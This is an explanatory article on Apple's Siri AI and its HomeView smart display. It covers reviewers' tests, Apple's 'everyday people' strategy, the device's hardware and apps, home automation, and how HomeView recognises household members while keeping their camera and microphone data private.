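The first testers, in June, mostly gave Siri AI short, practical requests, and it handled them well. Cult of Mac repeated Apple's three biggest demonstrations with a writer's own messages and other personal data, and nearly all the tests worked as well as Apple's examples. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026) repeated demonstration requests that its author had tried on the old Siri in 2018. The old Siri had always stumbled on a request for a romantic Italian restaurant "near my office", but Siri AI answered it flawlessly. A trial by The Verge, reposted in OODA Loop's *I tried Siri AI, and so far it actually works*, found that Siri AI could take a whole list of football games or school theme days from an email or flyer and add them to a calendar at once.

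Viticci used the assistant every day for a month and had a more mixed experience. It set several timers from one command. When he photographed a ship in the harbour at Gaeta, it correctly identified the Palinuro, an Italian navy training vessel, in about five seconds. He estimated that ChatGPT would have taken 20 to 30 seconds, mostly because he would have had to open the app and upload the picture.

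But Siri AI often failed at tasks inside Apple's own apps. It returned an empty list when he asked for the notes in a folder, could not get the songs from a playlist, and responded that a note containing a link had none. It shortened his list of overdue reminders, apologised when he objected, and did it again. It also could not carry out two actions in a row, such as finding his latest screenshot and putting a frame around it.

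Personal context, the main feature of the new Siri, never worked in his tests. Siri AI reliably found recent text messages but struggled with older ones. When he asked when his team had taken time off the previous summer, it missed the email that contained the dates. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's assistant for longer tasks, found the dates in one minute.

These results don't necessarily contradict Cult of Mac's. A demonstration usually involves a recent message, while Viticci was searching years of email. He asked in July whether the index could handle that much material, and a weak index would find last week's messages but miss last year's. Apple still had two months to fix it before the release.

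According to Christoffel (2026) in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, the technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests on the finished version and was impressed. Christoffel also called it a huge upgrade. He had long used Siri only for reminders, timers, music and messages while driving, because its failures had put him off trying anything else. These impressions can't show how far Siri AI has improved on the success rate of two-thirds to 80% that Apple reportedly measured in March 2025.

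### Siri AI and its competitors

In July, Viticci wrote that Siri AI's models felt two years old compared with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) still found them "subpar" at the September release and could not see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since then.

Sparks (2026), in *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri*, made a similar comparison with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. He called Siri AI "solid", but could do far more with Claude once he had connected it to other software. Both reviewers are heavy users of AI tools and ask much more of an assistant than most people do. For everyday questions, *The New Siri AI* found Siri AI good enough to replace other chatbots, and quicker to open than ChatGPT.

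Siri AI's main advantage is that it is built into the operating system. It is available from any screen, can search the user's messages, and can act in apps that other assistants reach only partly or not at all. MacStories gives the example of Apple's Reminders app, which Claude can connect to only through an older framework with fewer functions. Viticci argued in his September review that no other company could match this combination. That is fair to say of OpenAI and Anthropic on the iPhone, but Google makes both Gemini and Android, the operating system on most of the world's other phones.

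## The October 13 event and Apple's appeal to everyday people

Apple called its October 13 event "Welcome Home", according to Holt's *Everything announced at Apple's 'Welcome Home' event* (2026). John Ternus, who had replaced Tim Cook as chief executive in September, led the event. Herrera (2026) pointed out in *Apple's new home devices are a bet on its upgraded Siri* that it was his second major launch since taking the job less than two months earlier. The first included the iPhone Duo, Apple's first foldable phone.

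Reuters described a launch video in which several family members made requests of HomeView at the same time. The style surprised some regular Apple watchers. Lovejoy (2026) wrote in *Apple's frenetic HomeView video showed the one use-case for this device* that the video could hardly have been more different from the company's usual launch videos.

### What Apple announced

| Product | What it is | Launch details |
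|---|---|---|
| HomeView | Smart display with a 7-inch screen, for a table or a wall | From $299; on sale November 13 |
| Apple TV 4K | Streaming box with a newer chip | $299, according to Reuters |
| HomePod mini 2 | Small smart speaker | Siri AI to follow in a software update |
| Apple Home Collection | Accessories including a video doorbell, a lock and a thermostat | Developed with LG and Schneider Electric |

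The accessories were the least typical part of the launch. Ben Wood of the research firm CCS Insight found the partnerships interesting because Apple usually likes full control of the hardware it sells. He told Reuters that the collaboration seemed very deep on a closer look, and that Apple had made sure the design and engineering met its customers' expectations (The Straits Times).

Mohit Agrawal of Counterpoint Research compared the approach with those of Amazon, which bought the doorbell maker Ring, and Google, which bought Nest. He told Herrera that Apple can add home products quickly without buying a company and still control the experience through Siri and the Home app. The accessories also slightly ease the shortage of gadgets that work with Apple Home.

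Apple featured Siri AI prominently in the announcement, though the assistant was still unfinished. Apple promised a beta version for HomeView and the new Apple TV 4K, and a later software update for the HomePod mini 2. Herrera thought the new devices mattered less for their own sales than for getting more people to try the assistant.

### The "lunatic fringe" remark

Greg Joswiak made his best-known comment on Apple's AI that week in an interview with Andrew R. Chow, not at the event, and the comment was not about HomeView. The interview was for TIME's profile *John Ternus Is Engineering a New Era for Apple* (2026), which appeared on October 15, when the magazine named the iPhone Duo one of the year's best inventions.

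Chow writes that Apple's executives believe they are building a modest, personalized and private form of AI that will help ordinary people "as opposed to merely dazzling Silicon Valley's 'lunatic fringe,'" as Joswiak put it. Heer's *Here's to the Normal Ones* (2026) reproduces this passage. MacRumors' *Greg Joswiak Says Apple Isn't Focused on Making AI for 'Lunatic Fringe'* (2026) also quotes Joswiak as saying in the interview that Apple Intelligence was for "everyday people".

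Chow uses the phrase in his own sentence and does not give the question that prompted it. The surrounding passage is about why Apple's leaders say they "aren't concerned" at a time when AI faces a popular backlash and other companies are pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The passage names no members of the fringe either, and other writers have identified them differently:

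- Lovejoy (2026), in *Apple is right about the wild west of AI*, took Joswiak to mean the most ambitious figures in the AI race.
- AppleInsider's *Joswiak* (2026) took him to mean Silicon Valley people who praise tools such as Claude and Grok.
- iTouch.hu's *Apple AI* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the interview, has Joswiak saying that enthusiasts for superintelligence are welcome to use Apple's products but are not the people Apple makes them for.

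The Hungarian version is a loose paraphrase, but it fits the passage best because Chow turns to superintelligence in the next sentence. AppleInsider's reading would cover many more people, and the passage doesn't show that Joswiak meant the users of any particular chatbot.

Some of the enthusiasts are also good Apple customers. Heer joked that they might be upset enough for refurbished Mac Studios to come back into stock. The Mac Studio is a powerful desktop computer that people buy to run AI models at home, among other things.

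### Apple's argument

Joswiak's language was new, but Apple had been making the same argument for more than a year. In June 2025, when the personal Siri was already late, he and Craig Federighi said Apple was not really in the same AI race as its rivals, according to AppleInsider's *Apple execs explain Apple's position in the AI race*. At the June 2026 developer conference, Joswiak said Apple's approach was to "build products for people" and not to do "AI for AI's sake", according to *Talking tech*.

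Apple's argument is that most people have no interest in AI itself. They want their phone to find a hotel booking or add a football match to the calendar, and they don't care which model does it. "We want to meet them where they're at," Joswiak told the interviewer Laurie Segall after the conference, in remarks quoted on longform.social. He wanted people simply to notice that their products and features had improved.

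Apple also argues that it is well placed to provide this kind of help because people already own its devices and keep their messages, photos and calendars on them. By this argument, an assistant built into those devices can be useful even if its models are not the best. Tom's Guide's *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT* reports that Ternus made this case in October, saying Siri did not have to be the most intelligent assistant. He went further in TIME, saying that even if another company builds superintelligence, people will still want to talk to it on an Apple device.

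Apple's other argument is privacy. Federighi told Segall that many people struggle to distinguish the information on their iPhone from the information Apple has. "Your data is yours and it stays on your phone," he said. That simplifies how Siri AI works, because the phone sends some personal text to Private Cloud Compute with its harder requests.

In the same interview, Federighi also rejected the idea of Siri as a romantic partner or a substitute for human company, according to iClarified, which reports that Apple does not want to design for endless engagement. By contrast, The Straits Times has reported that OpenAI's first hardware product will be a movable home speaker built as an AI companion.

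### Is it what people want?

The modest version of Apple's argument, that an assistant can be useful to most people without being the best, has good support. The business newsletter Stratechery concluded after the June announcement that Siri was not state of the art but was "good enough for the consumer market", as long as it worked. Early tests of short, practical requests on phones were mostly consistent with this conclusion.

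The contrast between everyday people and AI enthusiasts is harder to defend. ChatGPT has a very large general audience that uses it for recipes, travel plans and homework as well as programming. Many everyday people therefore already have an assistant for ordinary tasks, and Apple has to give them a reason to switch. Its best reason is access to personal information and apps, but that was the least reliable part of Siri AI in Federico Viticci's tests in July.

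AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf, could weaken the contrast further. Enthusiasts adopted them first, largely for programming. But a column quoted in Daring Fireball's *The Talk Show* (2026) predicts that by the end of the decade, people who want a ride home will tell an always-on AI agent instead of opening a ride-hailing app, or the agent will have already worked out where they need to go. If the column is right that agents will handle such ordinary tasks, everyday people will want what enthusiasts have now, and a less capable assistant will become a bigger handicap. The same column quotes an Apple executive who says, "We never think about shipping a technology", and responds that AI threatens to disrupt everything Apple has built around the iPhone.

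Public suspicion of AI probably helps Apple's message. In *Apple is right about the wild west of AI*, Lovejoy sided with the company and pointed to the growing backlash. But the backlash could also hurt a product whose main selling point is an assistant called Siri AI.

Apple also has to publicize the assistant. It says it built Siri AI for everyday people, but Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Herrera a month after the release of iOS 27 that the general public seemed largely unaware of the new Siri. Sag considered it a real improvement because it answers many questions that the old Siri passed to ChatGPT.

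### Will it sell more devices?

Apple's pitch suits the iPhone better than it suits HomeView. Owners of recent iPhones get Siri AI free. HomeView is a separate $299 purchase, and many of its likely buyers can already use Siri AI on their phones.

Paolo Pescatore of the research firm PP Foresight made a similar point on launch day. "AI alone will not be enough to convince households to invest in more devices," he told Reuters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple unveils new smart home products, showcasing updated Siri AI* (2026). He thought the opportunity was considerable because so many people already own Apple products, but that Apple would have to show its AI could do more in the home than respond to basic voice commands. He expected reliability, trust and ease of use to be decisive. Reuters noted growing worries that hackers could break into connected devices such as refrigerators and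 televisions, which makes it harder for any company selling a screen with a camera and microphones to win trust.

Other analysts told Reuters it was unclear whether Siri AI was competitive enough to draw people into a crowded market. Sag was more hopeful, saying Apple was "rebooting their entire approach to home." He thought a much better Siri would give the company another chance with products that had failed because the old Siri was poor.

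Agrawal was the most optimistic. Most smart speakers and hubs in people's homes are cheap devices that cannot run AI themselves, so he considered them "ripe for replacement". Amazon and Google had only just begun to update their hardware for their new assistants. He is probably right that the devices in people's homes are old and weak, but their owners may not want to replace them. US spending on smart speakers fell in 2024 and 2025, and a company can improve the assistant on an old speaker by running the AI on its servers.

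### Investors and the months after

Apple needed a new source of hardware sales. Reuters reported that investors were watching those sales more closely because regulators were putting pressure on the company's services revenue. In July, Apple had also given a disappointing revenue forecast for the quarter ending in September.

HomeView alone will struggle to reverse the decline in Apple's Wearables, Home and Accessories revenue, which fell 4% to about $35.7 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Herrera. Apple would have to sell about five million HomeViews at the full $299 to make up that drop of roughly $1.5 billion. The stronger financial case is that a family that runs its lights, locks and calendar through HomeView has more reason to buy another iPhone. Herrera expected the new devices to help Apple lock in its customers in this way.

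Apple's executives sounded confident in the days after the launch. In the TIME interview, Joswiak said of OpenAI's hardware plans, "We don't feel threatened" (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple SVP Greg Joswiak*). Apple has nevertheless sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. In Stratechery's view, one employee was guilty, but the suit "mostly feels like lashing out".

On October 20, AppleInsider's *Simplicity and Siri AI are the HomeView's killer features, says Apple* (2026) reported that executives had called Siri AI the "magic" of HomeView. Part of the magic, in their view, was how little people should have to interact with the device. This fits the pitch to everyday people, but it is a demanding standard because Siri AI must get most requests right the first time.

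Apple's leaders may be less united than they sounded. AppleInsider's *Apple leadership may have differing views on AI strategy* (2026) described a November report of continuing internal battles over AI, even though the company seemed to have kept to a strategy that its former AI chief, John Giannandrea, set nearly a decade earlier. When HomeView went on sale five days later, executives spoke instead about the years they had spent designing it and balancing its sound, privacy and Siri AI, according to AppleInsider's *Designing HomeView was a hard but fun journey, says Apple* (2026).

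## HomeView's hardware, interface and control of the home

HomeView is a square touchscreen less than half an inch thick. Apple sells two models, one on a speaker base for a table or counter and one that hangs on a wall. Both cost $299 and run the same software. Both must be plugged in to work, so people can't use HomeView while carrying it from room to room, as they can with an iPad.

### The tabletop and wall models

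A stainless steel hinge joins the tabletop model's screen to a domed aluminium base, so people can tilt the screen to suit a low nightstand or a high kitchen counter. The base holds a woofer, which plays the low notes, and two passive radiators, unpowered diaphragms that strengthen the bass. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Unveils HomeView*, described the missing base and woofer as the main difference in the wall model. MacRumors lists these specifications:

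| | Tabletop | Wall-mounted |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Height 5.38–6.82 inches and depth 3.78–5.13 inches, varying with the tilt | 5.73 inches square, 9.8 mm thick |
| Weight | 2.1 pounds | 0.63 pounds |
| Speakers | Two full-range drivers, a woofer and two passive radiators | Two full-range drivers |
| Colours | Silver, starlight, rose pink, space gray | Silver, space gray |
| Power supply in the box | 30-watt adapter and 1.5-metre USB-C cable | None |

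The wall model costs at least 20% more than the tabletop model once the buyer adds a mount, which isn't included. Schneider Home makes three. The cheapest, at $59.95, connects by USB-C and brings the total to about $359, but the buyer also needs a cable and a power adapter of at least 20 watts. A $79.95 mount uses the house's electrical wiring, and an electrician should install it. A third, due in early 2027 for $129.95, draws power through a network cable. The wall model leaves the counter clear but has weaker sound than the tabletop model. The security company ADT will install the wall model.

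MacRumors also reports that Apple is working on a more expensive HomeView with a 9-inch screen on a robotic arm, which could arrive in 2027 or 2028.

### Screen, sound and sensors

HomeView's square screen measures 7 inches diagonally. It has 1,088 by 1,088 pixels at 220 per inch, so each side is just under 5 inches long. This shape suits clocks, album covers and rows of buttons better than films, because a widescreen picture would fill only 56% of the screen. That picture would measure about 5.7 inches diagonally, roughly what a large phone can show.

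The screen is an LCD that adjusts its colours to the light in the room. Its brightness ranges from 500 nits, which Apple considers enough for a sunlit room, down to 0.3 nits, the dimmest setting on any Apple display so far. Low brightness matters most in a bedroom, where a bright clock would keep people awake.

HomeView's A18 chip has two fast processor cores and four that save energy. HomeView handles some Siri AI requests on the device and sends the others to Private Cloud Compute. On a compatible phone, people can choose how expressively and how fast Siri speaks, and HomeView will use the same settings.

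Four microphones, on the front, back, left and right, pick up requests from across the room. They can also detect the sound of a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm, and HomeView then sends an alert. The 12-megapixel camera is mainly for FaceTime, Apple's video calling service. Its Center Stage feature widens or narrows the picture as people move around or join the call, which is useful when the caller is cooking. HomeView also uses the camera to recognise members of the household.

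Other sensors measure light, movement of the device, temperature and humidity. The radios are Wi-Fi 6E, Bluetooth 6 and Thread.

According to Digital Trends, a Reddit user found settings for motion detection, live streaming and recording in HomeView's software files, which suggests that the device could eventually serve as a security camera. Apple had not announced this use when the report appeared, and companies sometimes leave settings in their software for features they never release.

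### Display faces and the Home Screen

HomeView shows a display face, similar to those on the Apple Watch, when nobody is using it. People swipe between the faces, some of which change during the day. The choices include clocks, the weather, a calendar and a photo frame. If the owner selects a shared album for the frame, relatives elsewhere can add pictures to it. The Flow face fills the screen with colours that react to people moving nearby, and another face shows Snoopy acting out the weather, holidays and sporting events.

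Two of the faces are for running the house. Home Modular puts thermostat controls, lights, video and scenes on one page, and Home Camera shows live pictures from up to nine cameras at once. In a three-by-three grid, each picture would be only about 1.6 inches across, large enough to show that somebody is in the garden but probably not who it is.

The layout also changes with the viewer's distance. From across the room, people see a few large items they can read at a glance, and more detail appears as they approach the screen. For example, a calendar could show just the next appointment to someone in the doorway and the rest of the day to someone at the counter.

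HomeView has a Home Screen behind the faces, with apps and widgets, small panels that show information such as the forecast without opening an app. Snell (2026), in *Third-party HomeView apps?*, found it surprisingly similar to an iPad's. Up to six people can each have their own version, which appears when HomeView recognises them. Anyone can start Siri AI by voice or by swiping down from the top of the screen.

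### Apps and the CarPlay connection

The likeness to an iPad ends with the apps, because HomeView has no App Store and its owner can't install anything on it. Apple supplies these apps:

- Messages, FaceTime, Intercom and Find My for keeping in touch with people and locating them
- Calendar, Reminders, Alarms, Timers, World Clock and Weather
- Music, Podcasts and the Safari web browser
- Home and Settings

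Apple's apps for audiobooks, classical music, news and television also appear, but only when an iPhone is connected.

Safari can open ordinary websites, which makes up for some of the missing apps. It can also turn a recipe into a list of ingredients followed by one step at a time, which is easier to follow while cooking than a long page. People can start a recipe, song, podcast, video or call on an iPhone and continue it on HomeView.

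Apps from other companies run on the iPhone and appear on HomeView through the technology behind CarPlay, Apple's system for using simplified versions of iPhone apps on a car's dashboard screen. HomeView doesn't keep a copy of the app, so if the person whose phone has the family's podcast app goes out, the app is no longer available on HomeView.

It was unclear at first which apps would qualify. Apple's announcement mentioned selected audio and video apps. Wired then reported that apps with CarPlay functions would be available, according to *HomeView Points to Siri AI as the Next Developer Platform* (Voorhees, 2026). Schwuchow took this to mean that any app that supports CarPlay would also work on HomeView. CarPlay also has messaging and navigation apps, so his version would allow many more apps than Apple had described. Anyone buying HomeView for a particular app may want to check first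 that it works.

Developers also need Apple's permission, called an entitlement, to make a CarPlay app. AppleInsider's *How CarPlay entitlements work, and why they're a problem for HomeView* (2026) called the application process "bafflingly analog" and urged Apple to simplify it for HomeView. Apple has good reason to be strict about what drivers can see, but that reason doesn't apply to a screen in a kitchen. In November, AppleInsider's *HomeView OS tour shows developers how locked-down the smart home hub is* (2026) found the software even more restricted than the site had thought.

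Using CarPlay gave Apple a set of apps on the first day, so it didn't have to wait for developers to write new ones for a device that nobody owned yet. But developers can't design anything specifically for a shared screen in the home, such as a chore chart that the whole family can edit. Voorhees had expected HomeView to be a new platform for apps and found the CarPlay arrangement odd. He saw Siri AI as the next platform for developers instead. Apps that make their functions available to Siri AI could be useful on HomeView without their own screen layout, but only if the assistant carries out the actions reliably.

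### Controlling the home

HomeView can serve as a home hub for accessories that use HomeKit or Matter, including ones a household already has. People can lock a door, lower the blinds or change the heating by touch or by asking Siri AI. Apple's example dashboard shows the thermostat, front door camera, lock, lights and a button for a "Morning Routine" scene on one page. A phone can do all of this, but a visitor, or a child without a phone, can also use a screen on the wall.

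Like the HomePod mini, HomeView has Intercom for talking to people in other rooms. It can also play the same music as HomePods and other compatible speakers through AirPlay, Apple's system for sending sound and video between devices. Guests can use AirPlay to play audio from their phones.

Automations make a hub more than a remote control. Suppose a family wants to run a dehumidifier in a damp kitchen whenever the humidity rises above 60%. The HomeView on the counter already has a humidity sensor, so the family needs only a smart plug and a dehumidifier that starts when its power comes on.

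1. A family member adds the plug to the Home app on an iPhone by scanning its setup code, and assigns it to the kitchen.
2. In the same app, they create an automation, choose a sensor as the trigger, and select the kitchen humidity rising above 60%.
3. They choose the plug as the accessory to control and set it to switch on. They can also limit the automation to certain hours or to times when somebody is home.
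4. They create a second automation that switches the plug off when the humidity falls below 50%.
5. The Home app passes both automations to the home hub, and the phone's part is finished.

Later, someone boils pasta and the reading climbs from 58% to 62%. The hub detects that it has crossed 60%, checks any conditions and switches the plug on. The dehumidifier runs until the reading drops below 50%, when the second automation turns it off. With a single threshold of 60% instead of two, the dehumidifier could switch on and off every few minutes. If another hub, such as a HomePod, is the active one, that hub sends the command instead.

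With iOS 27, the family could instead tell the Home app to "run the dehumidifier when the kitchen gets damp", but they should still check the humidity levels it sets.

### When the internet goes down

The dehumidifier should keep working during an internet outage, as long as the router still has power, because the sensor, hub and plug are all in the house and none of the steps uses Apple's servers. Apple's support guide says an iPhone can control accessories when it is on the same Wi-Fi network, so the buttons in the Home app should also work for people indoors.

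During an internet outage, anything that needs a connection outside the house will fail. People can't reach the hub from the office, make FaceTime calls, stream music or get new weather forecasts, and cameras can't save new recordings to iCloud. An automation that runs when the last person leaves may also fail, because it relies on people's phones to signal that they have left, and by then the phones are out of Wi-Fi range.

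Voice control during an internet outage is harder to predict. Siri AI needs its servers for difficult requests and current information. The A18 chip may be able to handle a simple command such as "turn off the lamp" without them, but households that want to be sure they can turn on a light will need an ordinary switch within reach. A power cut stops HomeView altogether.

### The LG and Schneider accessories

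The Apple Home Collection accessories from LG and Schneider Electric go on sale from December 2026 into 2027, according to Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Teams Up with LG Electronics and Schneider Electric*, so nobody could buy them with the first HomeViews. MacRumors lists these US prices:

| Accessory | Price | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| LG video doorbell | $249.95 | One camera for visitors and one for packages; rings through HomeView and HomePods |
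| LG indoor camera | $199.95 | Tilts down and stops recording when people are home |
| LG outdoor camera | $299.95 | Colour night vision |
| LG floodlight camera | $399.95 | Two floodlights that turn on when something moves |
| LG deadbolt lock | $349.95 | Unlocks as the owner approaches; also takes a PIN or a key |
| LG or Schneider thermostat | $199.95 each | Adjusts the temperature automatically; works with sensors in other rooms |
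| LG or Schneider temperature sensor | $39.95 each | Measures temperature and humidity in another room |

The doorbell, indoor camera, lock and one thermostat together cost about $1,000, more than three times as much as HomeView itself.

All the cameras can tell people, pets, vehicles and packages apart. The indoor camera tilts depending on whether the household's phones are at home, and people can also move it by hand. The tilt is a sensible answer to a common privacy worry, because people can see when the camera is facing the floor, whereas with a small light or an app setting they have to trust the software. The lock uses ultra wideband, a short-range radio that measures distance precisely, to detect the owner's approach. It works with the doorbell, so a person can look at a visitor on the screen and then open the door. In the United States, the LG thermostat can shift heating and cooling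 to cheaper hours if the household's electricity plan supports it.

Apple's *Home Accessories* page says that each device will connect with one tap when the owner brings an iPhone near it, and that Apple Home will encrypt its data end to end. It also lists more than 40 other thermostats and heating controls that work with Apple Home, from companies such as ecobee, Honeywell and tado, so the collection is optional. Its main attractions are easier setup and a matching design.

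Apple's most likely reason for using partners is speed, which the analyst Mohit Agrawal pointed to at the launch. LG and Schneider also bring experience that Apple lacks. Locks and thermostats have to fit a home's existing doors and heating system, which vary far more from house to house than anything an iPhone plugs into.

### What a buyer must already own

HomeView requires Wi-Fi and an iPhone or iPad running software version 27.2 or later, so a household with only Android phones can't use it. It launched in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India and Singapore, and resellers in South Africa also took orders. Siri AI on HomeView understood only English at first.

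Wilmot (2026), in *3 HomeView features that require an iCloud+ subscription*, counted three features that need Apple's paid storage plan. People also need the plan to keep recordings from their security cameras.

After setup, the functions available to each person depend on their phone:

| Who is using HomeView | What they can do |
|---|---|
| A guest, or a family member whose phone is elsewhere | Ask general questions, play music, control accessories, set timers, check the weather and see shared photos |
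| A recognised family member with an older iPhone nearby | Also see their own messages, calendar and reminders on the screen |
| A recognised family member with an iPhone that supports Apple Intelligence nearby | Also have Siri AI use their personal context and take actions in their apps |

For the last two, the phone has to be on the same Wi-Fi network and recently unlocked. An iPad can take the phone's place.

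A family with older iPhones can use HomeView as a speaker, photo frame, video phone and control panel for the house, and can talk to Siri AI about almost any general topic. But Siri AI needs a newer iPhone to find information in text messages, such as when Grandma's train arrives. Anyone who has to replace an iPhone to get that feature will pay much more than HomeView's $299 price.

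## How HomeView recognises people and uses their personal information

HomeView usually shows the clock or family photos to anyone who walks past. When it recognises someone who lives there, it switches to that person's Home Screen, where Apple says Messages, FaceTime, Calendar, Reminders and Find My show personal content.

HomeView has to pick the right person out of as many as six, often with several of them in the kitchen at once, while a phone only has to check whether the person holding it is its owner.

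### Face, voice and phone

HomeView can recognise people by face or voice, but neither is enough to bring up someone's messages. On launch day the blogger John Gruber asked Apple's staff how this could be safe with an ordinary camera, when the iPhone Duo doesn't let its owner unlock it by camera alone. They replied that Apple presumes a home to be a safe space, which Gruber thought reasonable. According to Miller (2026), in *Here’s how HomeView’s facial recognition works*, the staff also said that each person needs a recently unlocked phone or iPad on the home Wi-Fi, which they called a "registered personal device".

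Much of the security therefore depends on the phone. If the whole family is out with their phones, a burglar or house-sitter can't open anyone's messages on HomeView, even with a convincing disguise. The protection also depends on how "recently" is defined. A limit of a few minutes would lock people out whenever they left a phone on its charger, while a limit of a full day would add little protection.

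Sources disagree about when HomeView needs an iPhone or iPad with Apple Intelligence. According to Apple's announcement, one is needed only when Siri AI draws on personal context, but Miller reports that HomeView can't recognise a person at all without one. A family whose iPhones are too old for Apple Intelligence may want to check this before buying HomeView for its shared calendar.

HomeView relies on a person's other Apple devices, as AppleInsider's *No biometrics are needed for HomeView to show a user's personal data* (2026) reports. But it also stores face and voice models, which Apple has described since the article was published. These models are biometric data, so the article's headline overstates its case.

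Apple seems to have trusted voice recognition less than face recognition. In August, MacRumors found a set of Siri's replies for the unreleased hub in a Mac software update. If Siri couldn't tell who was speaking, or the device hadn't seen that person "in a while", Siri would ask them to come in front of the device and try again. According to MacRumors' *Home Hub Code Hints at Face-Based Profile Switching* (2026), people could also select themselves manually, and each person had to turn on a setting called Personal Content first. Apple may have changed any of this before the release.

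### What happens to the camera's pictures

Apple calls this kind of recognition ambient sensing, meaning that the camera and microphones monitor the room in the background. It explained the design in a security post in November, the week HomeView went on sale. In the post, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing*, Apple says that ambient sensing must never record audio or video, or expose either to the rest of the operating system.

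HomeView runs its recognition software in Secure Exclaves, sealed compartments separate from the main operating system. When HomeView starts up, one exclave loads the household's face and voice models and a database of identities from another exclave that stores them. It then compares the people in the room with those models. The main operating system receives only a simple signal, such as a notice that HomeView has recognised an enrolled person. The first exclave discards the raw pictures and sound after using them, according to *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

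An exclave has its own small operating system, built on the same core that Apple uses in the Secure Enclave, the protected processor that handles Face ID. A monitor with higher privileges than the main operating system keeps the exclave's memory separate from the main system's. Someone who broke into HomeView's main software should therefore still be unable to read the stored faces or watch through the camera during ambient sensing. Apple says it can't see this data either.

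The design is detailed and sensible, but the evidence for it comes from Apple. *Apple Reveals How Secure Exclaves Shield Camera and Microphone Data* (Kovacs, 2026) and Pogorelec's report are both based on the company's post, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the exclaves work as described.

When the camera light is off, HomeView isn't passing video to its main software, but the camera may still be analysing faces. In ambient mode, which doesn't require the light, only those simple signals leave the exclave. In active mode, the main software can receive full video, for a FaceTime call for example. Before any full video flows, an exclave checks that the light is on, is bright enough and has been visible for long enough.

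Pogorelec lists protected indicators for both the camera and the microphone on the new iPhones, but only a camera indicator for HomeView. People may therefore find it harder to tell from HomeView's light what its microphones are doing.

One reply MacRumors found would ask a person to "temporarily allow ambient sensing" to verify their identity. This implies that people can switch ambient sensing off and still use the device, which would suit a bedroom or a household that dislikes being watched by a camera.

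Apple's security cameras handle faces differently. If a family uses face recognition with a doorbell camera in Apple Home, Apple stores the names and pictures of identified people outside the house, in iCloud, with end-to-end encryption so that Apple can't read them. The pictures come from the camera's video or, if the owner agrees, from the owner's photo library.

HomeView itself could soon store video. According to *Apple might be turning its HomeView into a security camera* (Mangalam, 2026), a Reddit user found settings in its software that would let it record through HomeKit Secure Video, the same iCloud system. A family that accepted HomeView because it discards its camera's pictures would then have to decide whether to let it keep recordings.

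### How it differs from Face ID

Face ID projects thousands of infrared dots onto a face to build a depth map, and also takes an infrared picture. A printed photograph fails because it is flat. According to Apple's security documentation, the iPhone also randomises the order of its captures and projects a pattern unique to that phone, which makes it harder for an attacker to feed in faked data.

HomeView has no Face ID. Its camera takes ordinary pictures, so its software has to judge from those whether a face is real.

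| | Face ID on an iPhone | Recognition on HomeView |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The face's depth and an infrared image | An ordinary camera picture, and the voice |
| Where it does the matching | Secure Enclave | Secure Exclave |
| What else it needs | Nothing for an ordinary unlock | A registered device on the home Wi-Fi, recently unlocked |
| What it opens | The phone, payments, purchases and apps | A personal Home Screen and personal content |

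HomeView's weaker check is easier to accept because someone who fools it gains less than someone who fools Face ID. According to Apple's *Face ID & Privacy*, an iPhone's owner can use Face ID to pay with Apple Pay, buy from the App Store and sign in to apps. HomeView mainly reveals information, though that information can still be valuable because many banks and websites send login codes by text message.

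HomeView reportedly locks a person's profile after three attempts with a fake face. Chawake (2026), in *HomeView anti-spoofing gives face fakers just three strikes*, hoped that this would stop siblings from spying on each other. The limit should discourage a child from holding up a photo of an older sister. However, it only applies to fakes that HomeView detects, so a picture good enough to fool the camera would unlock the profile on the first try. A child could also lock a parent's profile on purpose.

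### What Apple demonstrated

In the best-known demonstration, a launch video that Reuters described, several family members make requests of HomeView at the same time. To do this in a real kitchen, the device would have to separate overlapping voices, match each request to a person and answer the requests in a sensible order.

The video is good evidence of how Apple wants families to use HomeView, but Apple chose the people, the room and the takes, so it doesn't reliably show how well HomeView recognises people. A scene like this can also make recognition look better than it is, because many household requests don't depend on who is asking. For example, Siri AI can dim the lights for one person and set a timer for another without identifying either of them.

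The early reporting didn't settle questions about recognition. Gruber's account came from questions to Apple's staff, and MacRumors worked from text in unreleased software. A useful trial would be to enrol two sisters who look and sound alike and have each ask for her own messages a few dozen times, with both phones in the house. The error rate would be better evidence than videos.

### A question about a message

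Suppose Anna has agreed by text to meet her friend Leila at the swimming pool at 10:30 on Saturday. On Friday evening, while she is chopping onions and her iPhone is in her bag in the hall, she asks HomeView, "Hey Siri, when am I meeting Leila tomorrow?"

1. HomeView detects the words "Hey Siri". Until then, the sound from its microphones stays inside an exclave.
2. The recognition exclave compares Anna's voice with the household's voice models, and her face with the face models if she is in view. It passes on the result, which is that the speaker is Anna.
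3. HomeView checks that Anna's registered iPhone is on the home Wi-Fi and that she has unlocked it recently.
4. Siri AI works out that the answer is in Anna's messages. The searchable index of those messages is on her iPhone, so the phone finds the exchange with Leila and supplies the relevant text.
5. If the question is simple enough, the devices in the house produce the answer. Otherwise the question and the relevant text go to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers.
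6. HomeView tells Anna that she is meeting Leila at 10:30 at the pool, and can show the details on its screen.

Steps 4 and 5 are partly inferred from how Siri AI works on an iPhone. The phone might instead do more of the work and send HomeView a finished answer. Either way, HomeView doesn't need a full copy of Anna's messages, which is an advantage because the device sits in a shared room and could be stolen.

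According to Apple, Anna can also continue the conversation in the Siri app on her phone and ask how long the drive to the pool will take as she heads out.

**A guest asks for personal information.** Anna's brother-in-law Tom is staying for the weekend and asks HomeView when Anna is meeting Leila. His voice and face don't match any enrolled model, so HomeView should refuse. One reply MacRumors found begins, "Sorry, I'm not sure who you are." Tom's iPhone doesn't help, even if Anna has given him the Wi-Fi password, because nobody has registered it with HomeView. He can still ask questions that don't involve personal information, such as what time the pool opens.

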